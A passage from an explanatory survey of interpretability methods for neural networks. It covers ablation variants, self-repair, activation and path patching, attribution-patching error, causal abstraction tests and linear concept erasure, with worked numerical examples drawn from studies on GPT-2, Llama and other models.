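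Optimal ablation is meant to minimize spoofing. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because the damage from a random replacement is an average over the constants it might turn out to be, and none of these does less damage than the best constant. All the methods in the table remove the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing. They find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

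They compared the methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, in a task where the model must name the person who receives something. For the median component, the importance measured by optimal ablation was only 11% of that measured by zero ablation, 18% of that measured by resample ablation and 33% of that measured by mean ablation.

The ablation method also changed how the components ranked. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with one obtained by substituting activations from a matched prompt with different names, which keeps most of the input's other information intact. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation. Zero ablation would therefore give a considerably different list of the most important heads than the other methods.

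These results make a good case against using zero ablation to measure what a component conveys about the input. But optimal ablation can mislead someone who wants to delete a component. A component that outputs the same vector on every input has zero importance under optimal ablation, even if the model fails without that vector.

García-Carrasco and colleagues found a related difference when they pruned GPT-2 small to the parts it needs to complete three-letter acronyms. They could remove at most about 20% of the parameters with zero ablation before accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation let them remove 33%, leaving two attention heads and all the MLPs, and the model still got every test example right.

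### Self-repair

An ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. McGrath and colleagues found how common this is by measuring importance in two ways. They tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played.

The first measure was the direct effect, or what a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The final logits are a weighted sum of everything in the residual stream, so researchers can calculate each layer's contribution by multiplying its output by the model's final matrix, holding the rescaling before that matrix fixed. The second measure was how much the same logit fell when they ablated the layer using activations from 15 other prompts.

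McGrath and colleagues expected the second number to be at least as large as the first, since an ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller. To find out why, they ablated one layer and recomputed the direct effects of all the others. Ablating the attention block in layer 18, for example, made the one in layer 20 contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation.

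The two kinds of change together restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. In layer 23 of 32, a linear fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout had earlier been proposed as the cause because it might make a network robust to such losses.

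Rushing and Nanda extended the experiment from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They ran models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families on text from The Pile, a large training corpus, with a million tokens for most of the smaller models. They replaced one head at a time with its activation on unrelated text and defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

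If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, though it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

Part of the effect comes from the rescaling step before the final matrix, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive

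change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, although no other component has changed its output. By a rough measure, rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. It was strongest under zero ablation. Zero-ablating one head of a small Pythia model reduced the norm of the residual stream on every token examined.

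Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that partly cancel earlier components. In Rushing and Nanda's example, one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Zeroing the first removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most active one offset at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differed between prompts, and in a small Pythia model no neuron was among the ten most active on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

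Self-repair makes a small ablation effect ambiguous. The component may have contributed nothing, or later components may have replaced a large contribution. Measuring the component's direct effect can reveal the second case, but only if it writes the answer into the residual stream itself. If other components process its output first, it has little direct effect to measure. Rushing and Nanda are somewhat reassured by how enormously importance varies between components. Even a head that loses most of its measured effect to self-repair may still stand out from the many that do almost nothing. Borderline components are harder to judge, especially if self-repair affects some of them more than others.

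### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that components which seem to react to an ablation are following a rule that already applied before it. They reject the conclusion that self-repair has no single mechanism. An ordinary ablation can't test whether the rule already applied, because it compares the intact model with only one altered state. A component that switches on when another fails may look the same as one that always responds in proportion to the other. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in small steps.

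One study tested whether four language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, could judge short factual statements as true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, and the study kept only the pairs that a model judged correctly, between 478 and 598 per model. It measured the logit difference between the right and the wrong verdict. In each model, one or two MLP neurons were especially important. Replacing the activations of these core neurons with their activations from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the logit difference.

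Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2. Ahmad and colleagues set the neuron to

m − (λ/2)(a′ − a)

where λ is the dose. At λ = +1 the neuron keeps its ordinary activation. At 0 it sits at the midpoint, which no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the partner's activation, so its signal is inverted.

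Every other ablation also corresponds to a dose on this scale, but the researcher doesn't choose the dose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and −1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives the true statement a dose of −0.5, which partly inverts the signal, and the false one a dose of +0.5, which only weakens it. If another pair has activations of 5 and 3, zero gives the true statement a dose of −4, far beyond full inversion. Mean ablation has the same problem with individual pairs, and under resample ablation the dose depends on which activation the researcher draws.

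The next step was to measure what a later component does at each dose. With the core held at λ, Ahmad and colleagues overwrote the later component with its activation from the partner statement, where they had dosed the core in the corresponding way. They recorded how far the logit difference fell. This fall, E, is positive if the component supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it. Their law is that E is affine in the dose, meaning that it follows a straight line:

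E(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept, own, is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal. The slope γ measures how the component responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call the component a counterweight if it works against the core's signal (negative γ) and a relay if it reinforces the signal (positive γ).

In Mistral, for instance, the fitted line for one late neuron has an intercept of −0.393 and a slope of −0.398. The neuron lowers the logit difference by about 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 with the core at the midpoint, and it has almost no effect with the core inverted. Someone who compared only the first two cases would see the neuron's negative effect shrink by 0.40 and might call that repair. On the new account, the effect shrinks only because the neuron has lost part of the signal it was opposing.

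Of 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven of the other 13 had slopes near zero, and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance. Ahmad and colleagues say that the 68 components follow the law, but this test of the slope doesn't check whether the response is a straight line. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not be typical of language models, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

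They checked straightness separately by running the experiment at doses of +½ and −½ after fitting the lines at +1, 0 and −1. The typical prediction was off by 9% of the component's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This counts against a mechanism that stays inactive until the core's signal is nearly gone and then switches on. It doesn't show that the law is exactly affine, because any smooth curve would do well at doses between the fitted ones. A slightly curved line in fact fitted the new measurements better, with about a sixth of the error as measured by χ². Most responses level off beyond −1, so the law applies only from +1 to −1.

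Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten attention heads in GPT-2 small on the task of naming a recipient. Seven followed the law, and all of them were counterweights. Several were "backup" heads, which earlier researchers had identified because these heads seemed to take over when other heads failed.

Ahmad and colleagues disagree with Rushing and Nanda less than it first appears. Rushing and Nanda's example of a neuron that subtracts 0.7x already fits the new definition of a counterweight, and they too suspected that self-repair might be a by-product of something else. Ahmad and colleagues add a way to measure the response in the intact model. They also offer a reason why ablations give such noisy results, which is that the size of the change differs from input to input.

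Their evidence doesn't show that counterweights account for all self-repair. They found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, compared with the earlier figure of around 30%. But they swapped activations rather than deleting them, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream. They acknowledge that their check doesn't carry over to deletion, where rescaling remains a second mechanism. "Standing opposition" also doesn't describe every counterweight well. One direction in a Mistral attention head has an intercept of +0.302 and a slope of −0.083. It supports the correct verdict in the intact model, and does so more strongly when the core's signal is weaker, much as a backup would.

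The main experiments cover one task with a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the law holds when a model writes longer text. They also suggest that a counterweight may respond to many components at once, because dosing two core neurons together had more effect than dosing either alone.

### Size-matched controls

A component can also look more important than it is if the network is fragile where the ablation disturbs it. Mean ablation adds a vector to the residual stream equal to the component's mean activation minus its actual activation. Any other vector of the same size, added at the same place, might do as much harm.

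*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) tested this on a family of image classifiers. MambaVision combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which scan the image patches in sequence and update a running summary. For each block, Kousar and Zia compared the real ablation with a control that adds the same numbers in a different order. If the ablation adds (3, 0, −1), the control might add (0, −1, 3). The two vectors have the same magnitude, but the second is no longer related to what the block computed. They used the same reordering for all 50,000 test images and repeated the experiment with ten different reorderings per block.

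In the smallest model, ablating the first attention block of the third stage lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, the largest effect of any block. The control for that block lowered accuracy by 1.29 points. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the real and control ablations differed by only 0.016 points, and only one block's ablation lowered accuracy significantly more than its control. Ranking the blocks' importance by ablation effect therefore mostly reflected how sensitive the network was at each position.

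Kousar and Zia also tried the control on two classifiers with only attention blocks, because a control that always matched the real ablation would be useless. The control and the real ablation often differed, with real ablations doing up to 4.2 points more damage in DeiT-Small and up to about one point more in Swin-T. Part of the contrast with MambaVision arises because MambaVision loses little from any single ablation, an average of 0.34 points in the smallest model compared with 1.66 in Swin-T. Relative to total damage, the effect of a block's content was similar in the smallest MambaVision model (0.20) and Swin-T (0.24), but much larger in DeiT-Small (0.91). On their scale, 1 means that content effects are as large as the damage itself.

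Reordering can cause its own problems by moving large values into channels where values are normally small. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the reordering control lowered performance by 10.1 points, while the real ablation lowered it by only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control that left every value in place but flipped the signs of about half. In MambaVision, the two controls gave almost the same result.

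The blocks' content mattered much more when Kousar and Zia ablated several blocks at once. Removing all six attention blocks lowered performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. A control that disturbed all six by the same amounts, and kept the disturbances aligned with one another, lowered it by 7.8 points. The blocks evidently carry information that the network can do without when one block is missing but not when all six are. Kousar and Zia can't tell whether this is a property of attention, because MambaVision always places its attention blocks after the Mamba blocks within a stage.

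### Necessity and sufficiency

If the behaviour disappears after an ablation but survives a matched control, the component was necessary for it on the inputs tested and with that replacement value. This result gives little evidence about whether the component is sufficient, meaning that it could produce the behaviour with most of the network gone. In McGrath and colleagues' experiments, ablating early layers had large effects on the answer, although these layers contributed almost nothing directly to its logit. Later layers had to turn the early layers' output into an answer.

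A component can also be sufficient without being necessary. If two heads can each supply a name, ablating only one will leave the other to supply it, so neither head will seem to matter. The same is true of "great" and "superb" in the review that contained both.

To test sufficiency, the researcher does the opposite and ablates everything except the chosen components. The pruning method of García-Carrasco and colleagues comes close to this. It works backwards from the last layer and permanently removes each head or MLP if ablating it changes the model's predictions by less than a set amount. In one task, GPT-2 small was given a sentence about a war that began in 1732 and had to complete it with a later year. The method removed 83% of the parameters, not counting those that convert between tokens and vectors, and the remaining model was still right 99.8% of the time.

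The surviving components could do the task when combined with the fixed vectors that mean ablation had substituted for the others. They included only a quarter of the heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand as part of the mechanism. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that some of the missing heads contributed very little and that a constant could replace others. Their result shows that a smaller set of components can do the task, but not how the intact model does it.

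Ablation only removes information, so it can't show whether a component's activation is enough to change one answer into another. To test that, the researcher has to replace the activation with one that carries different information.

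## Replacing a component's activity with activity from another input

A researcher can give a component different information by replacing its activation with the one it had on another input. This method is called activation patching or an interchange intervention. Because the researcher chooses the other input, they can predict which answer the model should switch to.

### The procedure

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They call the first one clean and the second one corrupted. To find out which components produce the answer "Paris", a researcher takes these steps:

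1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property under study and have different correct answers. Both should contain the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations. This is the source run.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again as the base run, overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean value, and let all later layers compute from it.
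5. Measure the output, and repeat step 4 for every other component of interest.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda scale it so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean result:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching. The recovery is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75, so this one activation restores 75% of the difference. A negative recovery means the patch pushed the model further towards "Rome". If the model barely distinguishes the two prompts, the denominator is close to zero and a trivial change can produce a very large recovery value.

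The recoveries of different components need not add up to 1. Copying the whole residual stream at every position in any one layer gives a recovery of exactly 1, because the later layers compute only from the residual stream. A high recovery therefore shows that the relevant information passes through that point in the model, but the model may have computed it earlier.

### Restoring and inserting

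A researcher can also patch in the other direction, inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run. This tests whether the answer depends on the component's clean activation when everything else is intact, whereas restoring the clean activation in the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to bring back the answer.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the two tests would give conflicting results. A model contains two identical circuits (sets of components that together produce a behaviour) and gives the right answer if either works. The table compares this case with two others, for a model with components A and B. The effects are shares of the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs.

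| How the output depends on A and B | Effect of restoring A | Effect of corrupting A |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 100% | 0% |
| Both are necessary | 0% | 100% |
| Their contributions add equally | 50% | 50% |

A researcher who only restored activations would miss A in the second case, and one who only inserted corrupted activations would miss it in the first. Self-repair can hide a component when corrupted activations are inserted, in the same way a duplicate does.

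If both prompts are ordinary sentences, either one can be labeled "clean" and the other "corrupted". Inserting a Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run is a corruption test if the Eiffel Tower prompt is labeled clean, and a restoration test if the Colosseum prompt is. With the labels fixed, the two tests differ only in which prompt the rest of the network is processing.

### Direct and indirect effects

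Patching came to language models partly through causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. In an example from Pearl, a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Aspirin therefore mediates part of the drug's effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a prompt and the model's next word.

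They studied gender bias, mainly in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model in their example gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio is 31.5% to 2.4%, or 13.1. Let u be the original prompt, u′ the edited one, and z(u) the mediator's activation on u. Write y(u, z) for the ratio when the model processes u with the mediator set to z. The three effects, averaged over prompts, are

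total effect = E[y(u′, z(u′)) / y(u, z(u)) − 1]

direct effect = E[y(u′, z(u)) / y(u, z(u)) − 1]

indirect effect = E[y(u, z(u′)) / y(u, z(u)) − 1]

For the nurse prompt, the total effect is about 93. The direct effect is the result of changing "nurse" to "man" while holding the mediator at its value for "nurse", so it measures all the influence that bypasses the mediator. The indirect effect is the result of keeping "nurse" but giving the mediator the activation it has for "man". This second intervention is an activation patch with "nurse" as the base run and "man" as the source run.

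Vig and colleagues patched neurons at the profession word in 2,873 prompts. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training. Patching a selected 4% of the neurons had as much effect as patching all of them, and 57% of those selected neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer.

The experiments on attention heads used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". They replaced "she" with "he" and patched the resulting attention weights into the run on the original sentence. Patching ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them, and the first six heads the search selected were all in layers 4 and 5.

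These shares make the bias look more concentrated than it is. Many of the remaining heads reduced the effect, so a selection that omits them can match the whole network's effect even though the omitted heads also influence the bias.

The neurons' separate effects added up to 4.0, while their joint effect was 112. Vig and colleagues attribute the gap to synergy between neurons, but some of it may come from measuring bias as a ratio. If two neurons each triple the ratio, each has an effect of 2, but together they multiply it by nine, for an effect of 8. On the logit scale, the two contributions would add.

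### Tracing facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used patching to find where a model recalls a fact, and called the method causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should answer "Seattle". They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. Then they restored the clean residual stream at one token and one layer and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

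The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. States at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, also had large effects, as expected, because the model's prediction is computed from there.

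Restoring only MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues then restored states while keeping the MLPs at that token frozen at their corrupted outputs. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, but those in higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention did not cause this loss. They inferred that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

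*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar pattern for 501 facts in the larger GPT-J, except that attention in the earliest layers also had a strong effect at the last subject token. Both studies edited facts in the layers that tracing identified, though these are not necessarily the best layers to edit.

### Paths between components

Patching a head changes everything downstream of it, so the result doesn't show which later components used its output. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to identify those components. They wanted to explain how GPT-2 small predicts the recipient's name when a sentence first mentions Mary and John and then ends with "John gave a drink to". The model gave a higher logit to the recipient's name ("Mary") than to the subject's ("John") in 99.3% of cases, and the average logit difference across all cases was 3.56.

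For each sentence, they made a second one with three unrelated names. To test the path from one head to a chosen receiver, they computed the receiver's input using that head's output from the second sentence and all other heads' original outputs. They gave this input only to the receiver and let the later layers run normally. If the logit difference fell, the head's original output had contributed to the answer through that path.

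They started with the logits as the receiver and worked backwards. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, the name movers, directly raised the logit difference. On average, they gave 59% of their attention to the recipient's name, and they copied whatever name they attended to. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lowered the logit of whatever name they attended to.

Next, they looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend and found four in layers 7 and 8, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Those four depend on heads that are active at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before. These heads mostly transmit position information. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different position signal produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the four heads themselves. Patching in outputs from sentences with a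 different name in the same position produced less than 8% of that drop.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. It finds the names, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the other. Wang and colleagues checked it by mean-ablating the heads outside the circuit, which left 87% of the logit difference. They also predicted that mentioning Mary, the recipient, twice would cause errors, because the circuit discards repeated names. With an extra sentence about the recipient, the model rated the subject's name as more likely than the recipient's 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about the subject instead, the rate was 0.4%.

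The circuit also failed a test of whether it contains every component that matters. If it did, removing some of its heads should reduce performance as much in the full model as in the circuit alone. A search for counterexamples found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original value. One reason is that the model has backup heads, which took over when all three name movers were removed, so the logit difference fell by only 5%. The circuit therefore describes well how the intact model handles these sentences, but it does not include everything in the model that can do the task.

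### How the set-up changes the conclusion

Zhang and Nanda repeated parts of both studies with different choices of corrupted prompt and measure. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLP effects around layer 16. When they instead replaced the subject with a similar one, as in the Eiffel Tower example, the peak barely stood out. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject.

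Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information. In the indirect-object task, the name movers put 58% of their attention on the recipient on clean prompts. With noise, they put 26% on the recipient and 21% on the subject. Restoring the four heads that direct their attention brought back the full logit difference after a name swap (a recovery of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. Swaps are also not always flatter than noise, and they produced the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

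The choice of measure also affected where the fact seemed to be. The table shows the total effect of MLPs at the last token of the subject's name divided by their effect at the name's middle tokens.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, a combination that shows the largest effect at the last token. If logit difference is measured instead, the middle tokens have the larger effect. The two measures can give different results because probability is not proportional to logit difference. In the earlier example with logit differences of 3, −1 and 2, suppose "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers. The probability of "Paris" is then 95% in the clean run, 27% in the corrupted run and 88% after patching. Recovery is therefore 90%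 when measured by probability but 75% when measured by logit difference.

Measuring a patch's effect by probability also hides components that work against the right answer. After a name swap, the recipient's name had an average probability of only 3%, so a patch could lower that average by at most three percentage points. Measuring probability therefore missed one of the two negative name movers, which measuring logit difference detected.

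Results also depend on which words differ between the prompts. Tests that changed only the second mention of the subject missed most of the name movers, while tests that changed the two names at the start of the sentence found all three with almost every technique. Each pair of prompts traces different information, so a component missed with one pair may still be part of the mechanism.

Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring MLPs at once. Zhang and Nanda found that, when they corrupted the input with noise and measured effects by probability, this gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. Restoring several layers together measures their joint effect and can make a weak single-layer peak look strong. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first, corrupting the input by swapping words instead of adding noise, and using logit difference as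 the metric.

### Misleading comments in code

In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) followed much of this advice to study how language models read code that contradicts its description. They wrote 45 short Python functions and made two conflicting versions of each. One changed a word in a comment or name, such as "even" to "odd", and the other changed the code. Four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, had to predict the output. Conflicts lowered their accuracy by 39.7 percentage points on average, and many of the wrong answers matched the misleading description.

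To see where the conflict entered the computation, Abdelsalam and colleagues patched the residual stream one position and layer at a time, in both directions. For each group of positions, they took the layer with the highest recovery:

| Position | Median recovery | Typical layer of the peak (of 28 or 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed text | 1.01 | 2 |
| Intermediate tokens above the threshold | 0.52 | 10–11 |
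| Last token | 1.00 | 23–26 |

The experiment's design almost guarantees the two values near 1. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only in the changed text, so copying that text's activations turns one run into the other. At the end of the network, the model computes its answer from the last token's activations, so copying those activations also copies the answer.

The middle row is more informative. Across the 720 comparisons, the median number of intermediate tokens with a recovery of at least 0.3 was one, so the conflict reaches the answer through few places. The 0.52 is less meaningful because it excludes everything below that threshold and uses the best layer for each comparison. The results were similar in both directions. Abdelsalam and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the comparisons whose denominator was close to zero.

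The models are small and old by 2026 standards, and patching whole residual streams can't identify the heads or MLPs involved. Abdelsalam and colleagues suggest path patching as a next step.

### Estimating patches with gradients

Activation patching takes a separate run for every component, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the computation that training uses to obtain gradients. If a is the component's activation in the base run and a′ its activation in the source run, the estimate is

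estimated effect = gradient × (a′ − a)

where the gradient says how fast the output changes as a changes. For a vector of activations, the product is a dot product. The estimate is exact if the output depends on a in a straight line, and otherwise it can be badly wrong.

*AtP\** (2024) identifies two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One is when attention is saturated. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens whose scores differ by 10. The softmax gives the first token 99.995% of the attention, and a patch that reverses the difference to −10 removes nearly all of it. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, with a gradient of 0.000045. Multiplying this by the change of −20 gives an estimated effect of −0.0009, when the true effect is about −1.

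The other failure occurs when a component has large positive and negative effects that nearly cancel. A small error in either can bring the estimate close to zero. *AtP* handles saturation by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only after that step. For cancellation, it applies dropout to the backward pass, which removes random parts of the gradient so that the opposing effects cancel less closely. It also proposes patching random groups of the components that seemed unimportant, to bound how large an effect the estimate could have missed.

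Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give a general formula for the error. With δ = a′ − a, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation,

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

They found that the first term depends mainly on how the rest of the network responds, not on the component's own curvature. The two kinds of curvature differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Using the component's own curvature to correct the estimate gave errors above 750%, which was worse than leaving it uncorrected.

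One more backward pass gives the correction term. Dividing its size by that of the original estimate gives a warning score, where a value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the attention example, the correction is −0.009 and the score is 10, which correctly flags the estimate as unreliable. But adding the correction gives only −0.01, still far from −1, because the remaining error is small only for small changes.

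Zhang and Wang therefore also split large changes into several steps and compute a new gradient and correction at each. Five steps bring the attention example to −0.86. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. A researcher can use the low-compute estimate for every component and apply the correction only to those with a high warning score.

### Testing a hypothesised algorithm

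A researcher can know that a component matters without knowing what it computes. An interchange intervention can test a proposed algorithm by making the same swap in the algorithm and in the network, then checking whether their outputs match. Geiger and colleagues developed this method as a practical test of causal abstraction, the idea that a simple causal model can describe a network at a higher level.

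Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes s = a + b, stores s in a component h, and then adds c. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source input. In the algorithm, replacing s with its source value gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the researcher copies h from the source run into the base run. If the output is 12, the two agree. If h really stored only b, the output would be 1 + 5 + 3 = 9. The score is

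interchange intervention accuracy = swaps with equal outputs / all swaps

A high score is weak evidence if a wrong hypothesis could also pass the swaps. If a + b is the same for both inputs, the algorithm predicts no change in the output, so a component that the network ignores would pass. With yes-or-no outputs, a wrong hypothesis may predict the output correctly about half the time, so the score needs to be compared with that of an unrelated component. A low score doesn't rule out the algorithm, since the network may store s in a subspace of h or across several components.

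Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, proposed that language models answer questions about a text with a two-step algorithm, in which the middle layers identify what the prompt asks for and the late layers find it in the text. To test this, they took the residual stream at the last token, in a middle layer, from a prompt that asked for the city in a story, and copied it into a run with a different story and question. The model then named the city in the second story, as expected if it uses this algorithm.

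They ran such tests on 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, using tasks that ranged from translation to coding. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the predicted answer received more than 70% of the probability that the correct answer normally received. This criterion is looser than exact agreement, but the tests covered far more models and tasks than the study of the indirect-object circuit.

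In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Erik points out that a hypothesis can pass a test that compares only final outputs even if it includes steps the network never performs, provided those steps don't affect the output. Swapping one variable at a time is also too weak a test. Suppose a network makes five copies of a computation and outputs the majority result. Changing one copy never changes the majority, so a hypothesis that assigns the copies different functions can pass if it also predicts no change. Swapping several copies at once can expose the mistake.

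Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, makes only the swaps that should have no effect if the hypothesis is true. If h depends only on a + b, a researcher can compute h from (3, 0) instead of (1, 2), and the network's output should still be 6. The method also replaces everything irrelevant under the hypothesis with activations from random inputs. If a component influences the output through several paths, each path can receive a different input. Causal scrubbing therefore mixes more inputs than ordinary interchange interventions can and may reveal errors they miss. However, its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

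Erik shows that causal scrubbing can be more lenient than interchange intervention accuracy, although researchers often treat it as the stricter test. Under the hypothesis that every component matters and transmits all the information it receives, causal scrubbing allows no swaps, so the hypothesis passes the test for any network. Causal scrubbing also averages the outputs over many inputs before comparing them, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Interchange intervention accuracy would count each of those errors because it compares outputs one swap at a time.

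## Erasing or adding a direction in the activations

Activation patching replaces all the information a component carries about the input. Changing one concept while keeping the rest requires a finer edit, and switching off single neurons rarely achieves this. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Naseem (2026) summarises in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping combinations of neurons, so each concept involves many neurons that also respond to unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore edit directions in the activations, which correspond to combinations of neurons, instead of single neurons.

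Let h be an activation vector and v a direction of length 1. The dot product c = v·h measures how far h extends along v. The table shows the three basic edits for h = (3, 1) and v = (1, 0).

| Edit | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Erase | h − cv | (0, 1) |
| Add, with α = 2 | h + αv | (5, 1) |
| Reflect | h − 2cv | (−3, 1) |

The second number never changes, because the second neuron's axis is perpendicular to v. Here v points along the first neuron's axis, so erasing v is the same as setting that neuron to zero. Suppose instead that the concept lies along (0.6, 0.8), which makes c equal to 2.6. Setting the first neuron to zero again gives (0, 1), which still has a component of 0.8 along the concept's direction. Erasing the direction gives (1.44, −1.08), which changes both neurons and leaves no component along that direction.

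### Finding what to erase

Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a series of linear probes to find the directions to erase. The researcher erases the direction the first probe uses, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Erasing a concept by removing the direction each probe uses usually takes several rounds. Suppose the average activations for nouns and verbs differ by (2, 1), and the first probe uses only the direction (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves the averages differing by (0, 1), so a second probe can still distinguish nouns from verbs.

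LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, removes the whole difference in average activation between values of a property in one step. It relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can predict the property better than a constant guess if these averages are equal. LEACE rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions along which the average changes with the property, and reverses the rescaling. Of all the linear edits that make the averages equal, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For a property with k values, it removes at most k − 1 directions.

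Both methods erase only what a linear classifier can detect. If a component outputs +1 or −1 equally often for one class and always 0 for the other, the average output is 0 for both classes, so LEACE changes nothing. A later layer that squares the output can still distinguish the classes.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to test whether BERT uses the linguistic properties that probes can decode from it. They erased one property at a time from the last layer's activations and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any edit was 94%.

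Erasing hundreds of directions would damage any model, whatever those directions encode. So for each property, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

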